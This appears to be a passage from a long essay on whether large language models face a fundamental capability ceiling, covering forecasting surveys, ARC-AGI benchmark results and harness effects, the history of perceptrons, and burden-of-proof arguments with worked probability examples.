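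The survey also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these as the probabilities of the scenarios, but they are forecasts of vote shares. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", the forecast would be 23%, even though everyone would also be certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute corrected its report and announcement after readers pointed out the error, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

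### A stall is possible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030 rather than a single forecast. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed the scenarios and found them all plausible. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems still make too many mistakes to work without a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows. In the third, it continues, and AI systems do many professional tasks that take people a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

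In the stalled scenario, existing approaches "hit fundamental limits" after 2025. The causes it lists include shrinking returns from larger training runs, trouble getting chips, a fall in investment and a lack of new algorithms, most of which are practical limits. The limit in the historical parallel was also practical. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots, although military aircraft went on to fly much faster. The scenario illustrates how progress could stop for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that LLMs can't reach human level.

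Events in 2026 have ruled out a stall starting immediately after 2025. The report also calculated that if the seven-month trend held, systems could complete software projects lasting hours, at 80% reliability, by 2027 or 2028. Mythos reached three hours about three months after the report was published. A stall could still begin later, and the report acknowledges that researchers can't reliably predict where diminishing returns will start to limit progress.

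Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the report, told The Guardian around the end of 2025 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" (quoted in Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). He meant an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly, which would delay progress but not necessarily impose a permanent ceiling. He added that stalling was "a minority scenario" and that continued progress was more likely. The two remarks are consistent, though quoting only one could make him seem more sceptical or more confident than he is.

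### Four lines that LLMs were not supposed to cross

Carlini asked people to name a limit in advance and suggested four for anyone who couldn't think of one. He already considered the first three partly wrong in March 2025.

One past prediction was that LLMs could never learn a new board game from its rules, because they can't generalise from a small amount of data. Since then, models have learned unfamiliar games without seeing the rules, in a test called ARC-AGI-3. Sutskever may still be right that people generalise much better than LLMs, but the original claim was that LLMs couldn't generalise from so little data at all.

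Another claim was that an LLM can't produce anything more intelligent than its training data. Carlini cites research in which LLMs trained on chess games between weak players played better than any of them. Imitation can produce this result. Suppose that in each position 40% of weak players find the best move and no more than 20% make the same mistake. A model that always plays the most common move will then choose the best one every time, because the players' mistakes are spread across different moves. This wouldn't work in positions where most players make the same mistake, but reinforcement learning can take a model further than imitation does.

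The third barrier on Carlini's list was finite computational depth, which LLMs get around by writing out a chain of thought. The last was that LLMs can't generate new knowledge. In 2025, Carlini thought this was perhaps the only one that might hold, though he found it hard to state formally. GPT-6 Astra got past it in the plain sense that it solved Erdős problems whose answers nobody had known.

Carlini chose these lines as examples of what other people believed, so their failure doesn't show how most such claims turn out. His account of his own mistake is more revealing. In talks from about 2018 to 2021, he treated LLMs as toys that might help with a specific task such as translation but would never be useful in general. He kept this view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model whose ability to explain jokes he found cute. He was fairly certain that learning to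 predict the next token would never give a model an internal picture of the world, and that LLMs would therefore remain simple statistical predictors.

He was an expert on these systems, and the reason he gave for his belief still sounds plausible, but he had no evidence that it would hold for better models. He now insists on distinguishing "can not" from "currently do not". In 2025, he offered to write a paper with anyone who could propose a set of tasks that were trivial for people but that no model would soon be able to solve. He put the chance that LLMs would solve them within a year or two at about 70%.

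### A test designed to show what LLMs lack

François Chollet, an AI researcher who worked at Google for many years, did more than most sceptics to make his claim testable. In 2019, he published the first version of ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles should help very little.

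*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, summarises what Chollet believed at the time. He thought LLMs seem to reason because they have seen so many problems that they can match new ones to old patterns. In his view, they were fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, and even much larger ones would never do the work of AI researchers. That year, he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched a $500,000 grand prize for scoring 85% on his ARC-AGI test.

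LLMs were doing badly at ARC at the time, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had just got much better results from GPT-4o by having it write many Python programs and keeping those that reproduced the examples. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 passed the 85% mark, though it used far more computing power than the competition allowed. Chollet's team then released two harder versions of ARC.

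| Version | What the solver has to do | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o: about 5% | o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with harder rules | Leading models: low single digits | Best models: over 50% (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out how to win an unfamiliar game | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.37% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

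The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of 135 games with no instructions, not even about the goal, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People with no preparation solved all of them. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than a simple count of solved games would. A model's score on each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level but took five times as many actions would score 4%, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%. So a very low score could mean that a model failed or that it finished but used many more actions than the human. In at least one game, the low scores reflected failure, because no leading model got past the first level.

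### One model, two scores

Part of that failure came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was holding its models back. With a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories to fit in its context window, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game in which no model had passed the first.

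When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, tried it with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

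The difference in memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Where Astra succeeded in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as much, so the harness doesn't explain most of the improvement from Sol to Astra.

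The 99.9% is at least as relevant as the 62.7% to what LLMs can do, because the adapter contains no strategy for any game. It only lets the model remember its own thoughts, which the human players could do too. Researchers had shown in March how a harness can inflate a score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

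Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

### Was Chollet wrong?

Chollet revised his view when o3 passed the first test. He accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. But he thought it did so by searching through possible chains of thought, which made it a different kind of system from the LLMs he had criticised. He also said o3 wasn't AGI, and that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In March 2026, he added that a true AGI wouldn't need people to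 build it a special harness for each task.

So he has given up only part of his claim. If "LLM" means a model that only imitates text and answers without lengthy reasoning, he may have been right that it would never solve such puzzles, and developers have largely stopped testing this. But if the term includes models given the further training that nearly all LLMs now receive, the claim that LLMs can't solve novel problems is false. His prediction that they will never do the work of AI researchers is still open.

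ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, because he has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust this ability is, and he expects it to do best in fields where a program can check the answers.

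Whether Astra shows he was right depends on where its symbols came from. If OpenAI built in a separate component to handle them, he was right that neural networks needed one. If a neural network learned to write useful symbols as text, he was right that symbols matter, but wrong if he thought such a network couldn't learn to use them without help. Outsiders can't tell which happened until OpenAI publishes the design.

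### Minsky's two mistakes

A correct theorem once helped persuade researchers to abandon neural networks. The earliest kind, the perceptron, multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and checked whether the sum passed a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks had serious limits.

The simplest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the perceptron should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than t, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so any weights that get these three cases right also make the perceptron wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1.

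Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, a second detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. They doubted that this would lead anywhere interesting, but this was an intuitive judgement, not a theorem. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. According to an MIT Technology Review profile of Geoffrey Hinton, even in the 1980s people in the field had firmly decided that neural networks were a dead end. By the end of that decade, Hinton and others had popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers.

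A fundamental limit must survive modest redesign. The limit in the theorem did not, and showing this did not require finding a mistake in the proof. The theorems about a single pass through a transformer are similarly easy to misread as proof of a fundamental limit.

Minsky also made one of the most famous overestimates of AI. Carlini quotes his prediction from the 1970s that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Nothing close to it existed eight years later. Researchers then put their hopes in expert systems, which apply rules written by people, but those didn't lead to general intelligence either. So one of the most distinguished people in the field underestimated the approach that eventually worked and greatly overestimated how soon any approach would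 work.

Optimists have made the same mistake with LLMs on a smaller scale. In 2023, many people expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that called an LLM repeatedly to pursue a goal, to become effective agents. A year later, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* called the results "underwhelming" and gave difficulty with planning and novelty as the most likely explanation. Both the hopes and the diagnosis were premature, since agents built on better models were completing tasks of several hours within two years.

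### What the failures can prove

Many claimed limits on LLMs have proved wrong. As late as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". But the way people compile lists of these failed predictions makes failure look more common than it is, so a long list doesn't show that the next claimed limit will fail too.

A claim that LLMs will never do something can turn out to be false, but no amount of waiting can prove it true. Suppose sceptics had named 100 limits, of which 60 were real. As models improved, they would pass the other 40 one by one, and every settled claim would be a wrong one. The record would look just as one-sided if only five of the limits were real. The number that matters is how many old claims still stand, such as LeCun's about the teenage driver, but hardly anyone keeps track of them.

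Sceptics also tend to pick tasks that models narrowly fail, because those make the best demonstrations. These are the tasks a slightly better model is most likely to solve. When one does, we learn that the sceptics put the limit too low, but we learn little about whether there is a limit much higher up.

Some of the evidence for limits that LLMs later passed was also flawed. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* relied partly on planning tests in which LLMs did poorly. A reader found that the solution to one problem used a journey length that the question never gave and left out a meeting that the question required. In another test, researchers had replaced the names of blocks and actions with random strings of letters to stop models from recalling familiar examples. The post concedes that people would have found the disguised puzzles nearly incomprehensible too. Its author later added that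 OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block puzzles, even with disguised names, and that this should move people significantly towards thinking LLMs can reason generally.

Dated forecasts are a fairer way to compare the two sides, because either side can be proved wrong, whereas a claim of "never" or "eventually" can go unrefuted for a lifetime. Minsky's forecast was too optimistic by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have so far underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks and over periods of months or a few years. The *LLM Generality* post gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, would reach the grand prize mark on ARC, and only a 10% chance that LLMs would get there entirely on their own before hybrid approaches did. Forecasts like these can show whether someone's doubts are too strong or too weak.

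## Who bears the burden of proof

Forecasts that name a date take years to check. In the meantime, people on both sides of the argument about LLMs often say that the other side has to prove its case, and that their own view stands until it does. Whether either side is entitled to that default depends on what a burden of proof is for, which lawyers and philosophers were arguing about long before LLMs existed.

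### What the burden does in a courtroom

A burden of proof is a duty to supply evidence for a claim. If the person who has it doesn't supply enough, the other side wins without proving anything. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not.

Courts need rules about the burden of proof because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. They also refuse to hear some evidence, such as third-hand accounts of what a witness said. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) discusses the idea that burdens of proof make up for the resulting ignorance. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018) lists three main considerations for assigning the burden: policy, who possesses the evidence, and what is probable. In a model of litigation by Hay, the best rule minimises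 the combined cost of handling disputes and wrong outcomes.

None of this makes the winner's claim true. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point out that the law treats an unconvicted person as innocent whether or not she committed the crime. They describe a case in which New Zealand police found marijuana in a man's pocket. The judge dismissed the charge because the search was unreasonable, and would have done so even if the evidence had proved the offence. That rule protects people from illegal searches, but it is poorly suited to finding out who had marijuana.

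Dare and Kingsbury therefore separate inquiries that aim at truth from practices that mainly serve another purpose, such as protecting rights or preventing accidents. Such practices can have good reasons to favour one side. When the aim is truth, Dare and Kingsbury argue, "the burden of proof is on all of us alike", with a few exceptions. As a warning, they cite the response to research that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to publish in 1983, which linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium. Most doctors blamed excess acid and treated that view as the default. A 1988 trial clearly supported the bacterial explanation, yet the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

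The exceptions are cases where an unequal burden helps people find the truth. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they have the records. Someone buying a used car has to check it herself because the seller, who knows the car better, has a motive to hide its faults.

Both exceptions apply to LLMs. OpenAI knows GPT-4.5's loss and how GPT-6 Astra works, and outsiders don't. If the company wants outsiders to share its confidence in further progress, they can fairly ask it to publish this information. It also has a motive to make its models look good, so outsiders should run their own tests, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős problems. These duties depend on who has the evidence, so a company that believed in a ceiling and kept its data private would owe the same disclosure.

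### "Nobody has proved otherwise"

Arguing that LLMs have no ceiling because nobody has proved they have one is an appeal to ignorance. So is arguing that they can't reach human level because nobody has proved they can. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, and these two examples show why, since the same lack of proof seems to support opposite conclusions.

Some appeals to ignorance are good arguments, though. If you search a fridge and find no milk, you have strong evidence that there isn't any. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007) offer a way to tell good appeals from bad ones. They argue that courts have to make practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief in something, so it need not matter whether that belief passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt. On this Bayesian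 approach, evidence changes a probability, and finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find the thing if it was there.

For example, suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of being harmful. If tests that catch 90% of harmful drugs and never raise a false alarm find no harm, the chance that the drug is harmful falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If the tests catch only 10% of harmful drugs, it falls only to about 18%. In both cases nobody has proved that the drug is harmful, but only the first result is reassuring.

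The failure to find a theorem that sets a ceiling on LLMs is only weak evidence that there is no ceiling. Nobody has a theory of LLMs as good as the physics of balloons, so researchers might well have failed to find such a theorem even if there is a ceiling. Experiments that would probably have revealed a ceiling provide stronger evidence.

### Having evidence and giving it

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) disputes Hahn and Oaksford's view that legal burdens have little place outside the courts, arguing that the law's long experience can also help people analyse ordinary arguments. Part of the disagreement arises because "burden of proof" can refer to two different duties.

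Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish attitudinal from dialectical burdens of proof. An attitudinal burden is a duty to have enough evidence for what you believe. A dialectical burden is a duty to present evidence at a particular point in a discussion. They compare the difference to travelling on a visa, which you need the whole time you are in the country but have to show only occasionally.

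When people care only about the truth, both sides have the same duty to have evidence, and neither can pass that duty to the other. Evidence that raises the probability of a claim from 60% to 70% lowers the probability of its denial from 40% to 30%, so the standard cannot be stricter for one side.

One side of a debate can have a greater duty to present evidence, and that duty can shift to the other side. People have limited time, so someone who announces a working cold fusion reactor has to support her claim before others bother to refute it. Once she has given good evidence, the doubters have to respond. Aijaz and colleagues regard such assignments mostly as rules of thumb for efficient discussion, and these rules don't determine who is right.

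### Carlini's magic box

Carlini sees reasons to put the burden of proof on either side. He first says that if he claimed someone could build a magic box that does everything people do, only better, he would have to show that it was possible. He couldn't just tell doubters that they hadn't proved it impossible. A few paragraphs later, he considers someone who has shown a scaling trend across six orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase, and claims it will continue for another three. He suggests that he might then have to explain why the trend will break, but says he isn't sure.

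The difference between having evidence and giving it explains why both of his answers seem right. The magic box is an extraordinary claim, so its supporter has to give evidence first. A trend over six orders of magnitude is a serious answer, and a critic then needs to say more than "prove it". But the supporter still needs enough evidence for what she believes about the next three orders of magnitude. Dare and Kingsbury, by contrast, think a newcomer who challenges an established theory only appears to have a heavier burden, because the theory's defenders have already met most of theirs.

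Evidence also shifts the burden of proof only for the claim it supports. If the trend is that models' error in predicting text is falling, a critic who expects the fall to stop has to give a reason, but anyone who expects it to lead to human-level reasoning still has to argue for that.

### What six orders of magnitude should change

A calculation can show how much such a record should change someone's view. The example below uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the writers in this debate.

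Suppose LLMs will reach human level after growing by nine orders of magnitude, unless a ceiling stops them first. Before the growth begins, someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a ceiling along the way, equally likely to lie in any of the nine orders of magnitude. Each then has a 1/18 chance of containing the ceiling, and there is a 9/18 chance of no ceiling. LLMs now pass the first six without hitting a ceiling, which rules out 6/18 and leaves 3/18 for a ceiling in the last three and 9/18 for no ceiling. The chance of a ceiling is now 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

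So passing six orders of magnitude halves this person's estimate but leaves it well above zero. With a starting probability p, and k of the n orders passed, the general formula is

chance of a ceiling = p · (n − k)/n ÷ [p · (n − k)/n + (1 − p)].

| Chance of a ceiling at the start | After three orders | After six | After eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
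| 90% | 86% | 75% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

Passing six orders of magnitude divides the odds of a ceiling by three for everyone. Someone who starts at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) ends at 75% (3 to 1), and someone who starts at 10% (1 to 9) ends at about 4% (1 to 27). Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree. Assigning the burden of proof won't settle their disagreement, and they would have to discuss why their starting estimates were so far apart.

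A company that has passed six orders of magnitude can be more confident of reaching the end, but its chance of hitting the ceiling in the next order of magnitude has risen from 1/18 at the start to 1/12.

It also matters where people expected the ceiling to be. Suppose someone always thought that any ceiling had an 80% chance of lying in the last three orders, because the hardest abilities come last. Her estimate of the chance that a ceiling exists falls only from 50% to 44%. If she had given a 90% chance that it lay in the first six, her estimate would fall to 9%. Sceptics who predicted a late ceiling from the start therefore have little reason to change their minds. This doesn't apply to someone who named an early ceiling, saw LLMs pass it and then named a later one.

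Finally, the calculation assumes that people would notice a ceiling. Suppose the tests measure the wrong thing and so would miss half of all ceilings in the first six orders. Then another 3/18 of the probability survives, and the chance of a ceiling after six orders is 6/15, or 40%. Many disputes about benchmarks are about what share of ceilings the tests would miss.

### "Never" and the default trend

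In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on sceptics. He says that anyone who claims AI will never reach a particular alarming level can either model what drives progress or treat AI as a black box. Sceptics who offer a model should have calculated things like the growth of data centres and algorithms, and should be able to say where existing models go wrong. Those who treat AI as a black box should explain why they don't use the Lindy rule.

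It's equally reasonable to ask a confident sceptic and a confident optimist for a model. Alexander's default rule doesn't favour optimists as much as he suggests, because it predicts only how long a trend will last, and whether the trend reaches a given level also depends on how far away that level is. Under his rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 78% chance of lasting two more years but only a 25% chance of lasting another 21. If the alarming level is 21 years away at the current pace, the default is that the trend will end first, and the optimist would be arguing against that default.

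Critics on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, go further. After one writer put the burden of proof on anyone expecting AI companies' revenue growth to slow dramatically, a critic replied that a trend without a causal explanation is no evidence at all about the future. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Two more periods like that would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, over 24 times the output of the world economy. Everyone knows that won't happen, because they understand something about companies and economies that the revenue chart alone doesn't show.

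The critic is right that we can't tell from a trend how far it will go, but "no evidence" is too strong. For decades before anyone knew how aspirin worked, doctors had good evidence that it relieved pain. Researchers have also predicted the scores of larger models fairly accurately, though nobody can explain why scaling laws hold. We may need little theory to predict how the next model in a series will perform, but we need a lot more to make predictions about models a million times larger.

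An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. AI companies' revenue might have grown very fast even if LLMs were useful tools that would never reach human level, so that growth is weak evidence against a ceiling. Success on unfamiliar problems is stronger evidence, because several theories of what LLMs lack implied that they would fail at such problems.

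### An argument about deep thinking

The clearest example of people talking past each other about the burden of proof is an exchange on LessWrong. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicted that LLMs would plateau because they are good at shallow thinking but not deep thinking. Shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step work, including arithmetic of any difficulty. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as when someone comes up with a clever joke or a brilliant idea.

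Lunt blames the architecture, partly because a model has a fixed number of layers. Chain of thought gets around that limit, but Lunt considers it a poor substitute for the way people reason.

Lunt explains why by comparing an LLM to a person who must write down one word every ten seconds and then forget everything about the problem except the words on the page. The bottleneck is real, but the analogy overstates how much an LLM forgets. Attention lets a transformer draw on the internal values it computed at earlier tokens as well as on the words themselves. But it can't feed a result from its top layers back into the lower layers of the next pass unless it writes that result down.

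A commenter replied that Lunt's argument didn't meet the burden of proof. LLMs had been improving at an accelerating rate, and people had predicted plateaus throughout. The commenter said Lunt couldn't just point out that the things LLMs can't do are different from the things they can, because that was equally true before each earlier advance. He had to show that this difference was unlike all the previous ones.

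It is fair to ask anyone who wants to persuade others that a limit exists how their argument differs from similar ones that have failed. But an argument can resemble failed ones and still have a true conclusion. For example, forecasts that a dry spell is about to end may fail many times before one is right. The record of failed predictions of limits is also one-sided.

Lunt answered that LLMs had made no significant progress in deep thinking, and that benchmarks miss this because whatever is easy to measure tends to need only shallow thinking. Lunt admitted having no proof but insisted that nobody could say the hypothesis was wrong until someone measured deep thinking.

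Lunt is right that progress in one ability doesn't refute a claim about another. But if nobody can measure deep thinking, Lunt has no measurements of it either. Lunt's evidence is one programmer's impression of working with LLMs, which Lunt calls guesswork. The lack of a refutation doesn't support Lunt's claim, because it would equally support the claim that LLMs are improving at deep thinking twice as fast as at anything else.

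Lunt also says that the time needed for deep thinking grows faster than any fixed power of a problem's size, and that the unconscious mind copes by working in parallel. Parallel work wouldn't help much. If the work doubles with each added element, all 86 billion neurons in a brain searching at once could handle only about 36 more elements than a single neuron could. People must be using shortcuts, and Lunt would have to explain why LLMs can't learn them.

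The original post is stronger than this defence of it because it makes dated predictions. One is that by the end of 2027, AI still won't generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". Mathematical results from 2026 already count against that. GPT-6 Astra settled one of the hard Erdős problems in all six of its attempts, which is difficult to call an accident. Lunt could reply that proofs are shallow thinking, having already said the same of Olympiad problems. But Lunt's reason was that models had seen millions of similar problems, which is less plausible for a problem that experts had failed to solve. Lunt also predicted that AI would be able to beat many video games it hadn't played before, so the results on ARC-AGI-3 are what Lunt expected.

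In a follow-up, *Shallow vs Deep Thinking*, Lunt tried to measure the difference with board games. Even a player with deep insight has to calculate a few moves ahead, so Lunt compared models on simple and complex games. The models differed less from each other on the complex games, where they were "more equally terrible". We would expect this if LLMs had improved mainly at shallow thinking, but scores also bunch together at the bottom on any test that is much too hard. Games of gradually increasing complexity would show whether newer models get further before they fail.

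Lunt still has to provide a measure of deep thinking, chosen before anyone sees the results, on which people do well and successive LLMs don't improve. The commenter also has to give a reason to think the trend covers the ability in dispute. METR's tasks may not test that ability, because most have clear criteria for success.

### Will, cannot and don't know

The claims "LLMs will reach human level" and "LLMs cannot reach human level" could both be false, because LLMs might be able to reach human level but never do so if the money runs out. Someone might reasonably assign a 40% probability that they will, 35% that they could but won't, and 25% that they can't. Refuting an argument that LLMs cannot reach human level therefore doesn't show that they will, and each claim needs its own evidence.

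The claim that LLMs cannot reach human level has to cover training methods that nobody has tried yet. Aijaz and colleagues quote the philosopher Bill Lycan, who holds that someone who calls a thing impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument". This is a good reason to ask believers in a fundamental limit to make their case first. If they have no good argument, LLMs may be able to reach human level, but it doesn't follow that they will.

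For LLMs to reach human level, several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 75% chance that no fundamental ceiling exists and, if none does, an 80% chance that the data, chips and money will last. The chance that LLMs reach human level is then 60%, and the chance that they do so by a given date is lower. Anyone who predicts this therefore needs evidence about investment and engineering as well as about what LLMs can learn.

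Saying "we don't know" whether large language models will hit a ceiling can also be a claim. Aijaz and colleagues note that a committed neutral view, which holds that nobody should take a side, needs support like any other. A person who hasn't looked into the matter can say "I don't know" without having to give a reason. To defend "the evidence doesn't settle it," she has to go through the evidence, and "nobody could know" is harder still to support.

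Someone can be unsure whether LLMs will reach human level and still put the chance at 5% or 70% rather than 50%. Carlini has very wide margins of error, but he considers both extremes unlikely and expects something in between. Someone who says she doesn't know but makes plans that work only if LLMs stall is acting as if the chance were low.

### When the decision can't wait

Governments and companies have to make plans before anyone settles the question. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that we should require more evidence before accepting a hypothesis when a mistake would be worse. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

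Dare and Kingsbury describe a handyman who comes to clean the gutters, finds that his ladder is too short, and is offered another. He should want evidence that the new ladder is safe before he climbs it, and nobody has to prove that it is unsafe. Aijaz and colleagues add that he can have no opinion about whether it is safe and still stay on the ground, because a fall would be much worse for him than leaving the job undone.

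The same reasoning can lead two people with identical beliefs to do different things. Suppose both give LLMs a 25% chance of reaching human level within ten years. One is a minister who could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if LLMs reached that level. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, so she should go ahead. The other is an investor who could put $1 billion into a company that will return $3 billion if LLMs reach that level and nothing otherwise. He needs a chance above about 33%, so he should keep his money.

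Caution doesn't always favour the same side, so "better safe than sorry" can't guide a decision until somebody has compared the costs of both mistakes. If the minister's preparations also delayed medical advances worth $9 billion, their total cost would be $10 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 50% to justify them.

The ulcer story has this complication too. Dare and Kingsbury quote a critic of the usual account who points out that acid-reducing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks with few side effects, while the early antibiotic treatments had more. A doctor could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence before prescribing antibiotics than a scientist needed to accept that bacteria cause ulcers.

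People go wrong when they treat a default about what to do as a default about what to believe, or vice versa. A government that prepares for human-level AI hasn't shown that such AI is coming, and critics don't refute the policy by showing that such AI probably isn't coming. Similarly, an investor who stays out of the market hasn't given anyone a reason to believe in a ceiling.

### How to state a limit that someone can check

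Carlini's request that sceptics name a line in advance is useful whoever has the burden of proof, because it gives both sides something to test. To make a claim checkable, the claimant has to specify the task, the conditions under which LLMs will attempt it, the date by which the claim will be tested, and the result that would change the claimant's mind. "LLMs can't really think" includes none of these details. Someone who shares Lunt's view might say the following instead.

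| Part of the claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Learn a newly invented board game from its rules and beat people who have practised it for ten hours |
| Conditions | Any system built on an LLM, with notes, code and $1,000 of computing per game, but no human help; training runs have grown at least a hundredfold since 2026 |
| Date | 31 December 2029 |
| What would change the claimant's mind | Beating the median player at three of five such games would lower her confidence in a fundamental limit from 90% to 40% |

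The task should be one that people have done under similar conditions, since otherwise the limit might apply to people too. A claimant who bars LLMs from using tools should say so when making the claim, because adding that restriction later would look like an excuse.

The condition about growth separates a fundamental limit from a practical one. Without it, the prediction could come true just because investors lost interest and nobody built larger models. If training runs don't grow a hundredfold, neither side wins. The date is necessary because no one can confirm "never". If LLMs still fail at the end of 2029, after a hundredfold increase in scale, people who doubted the claim should take it more seriously, though the failure won't prove a fundamental limit.

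Carlini adds that the line should be the least impressive result that would still change the claimant's mind. Anybody would be impressed if an LLM settled whether P equals NP, one of the hardest open questions in computer science, so a sceptic who names that result risks very little. He suggests writing down something smaller and revisiting it in a year or two. Naming several lines also helps. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten predictions should expect one to fail, and shouldn't abandon her whole view when it does.

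Optimists can do the same, and Carlini did it for both of the futures he described in March 2025. If rapid progress was coming, he expected a paper or product to show how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one within a year or two. Otherwise, he would become much more sceptical. If a plateau was coming, he expected more models like GPT-4.5, little gain from further training, and perhaps a shortage of funding. Those signs haven't appeared so far, since further training has been the main source of progress. An optimist's claim is as hard to check as "never" unless she can name a task and a date by which models' failure at it would lower her confidence.
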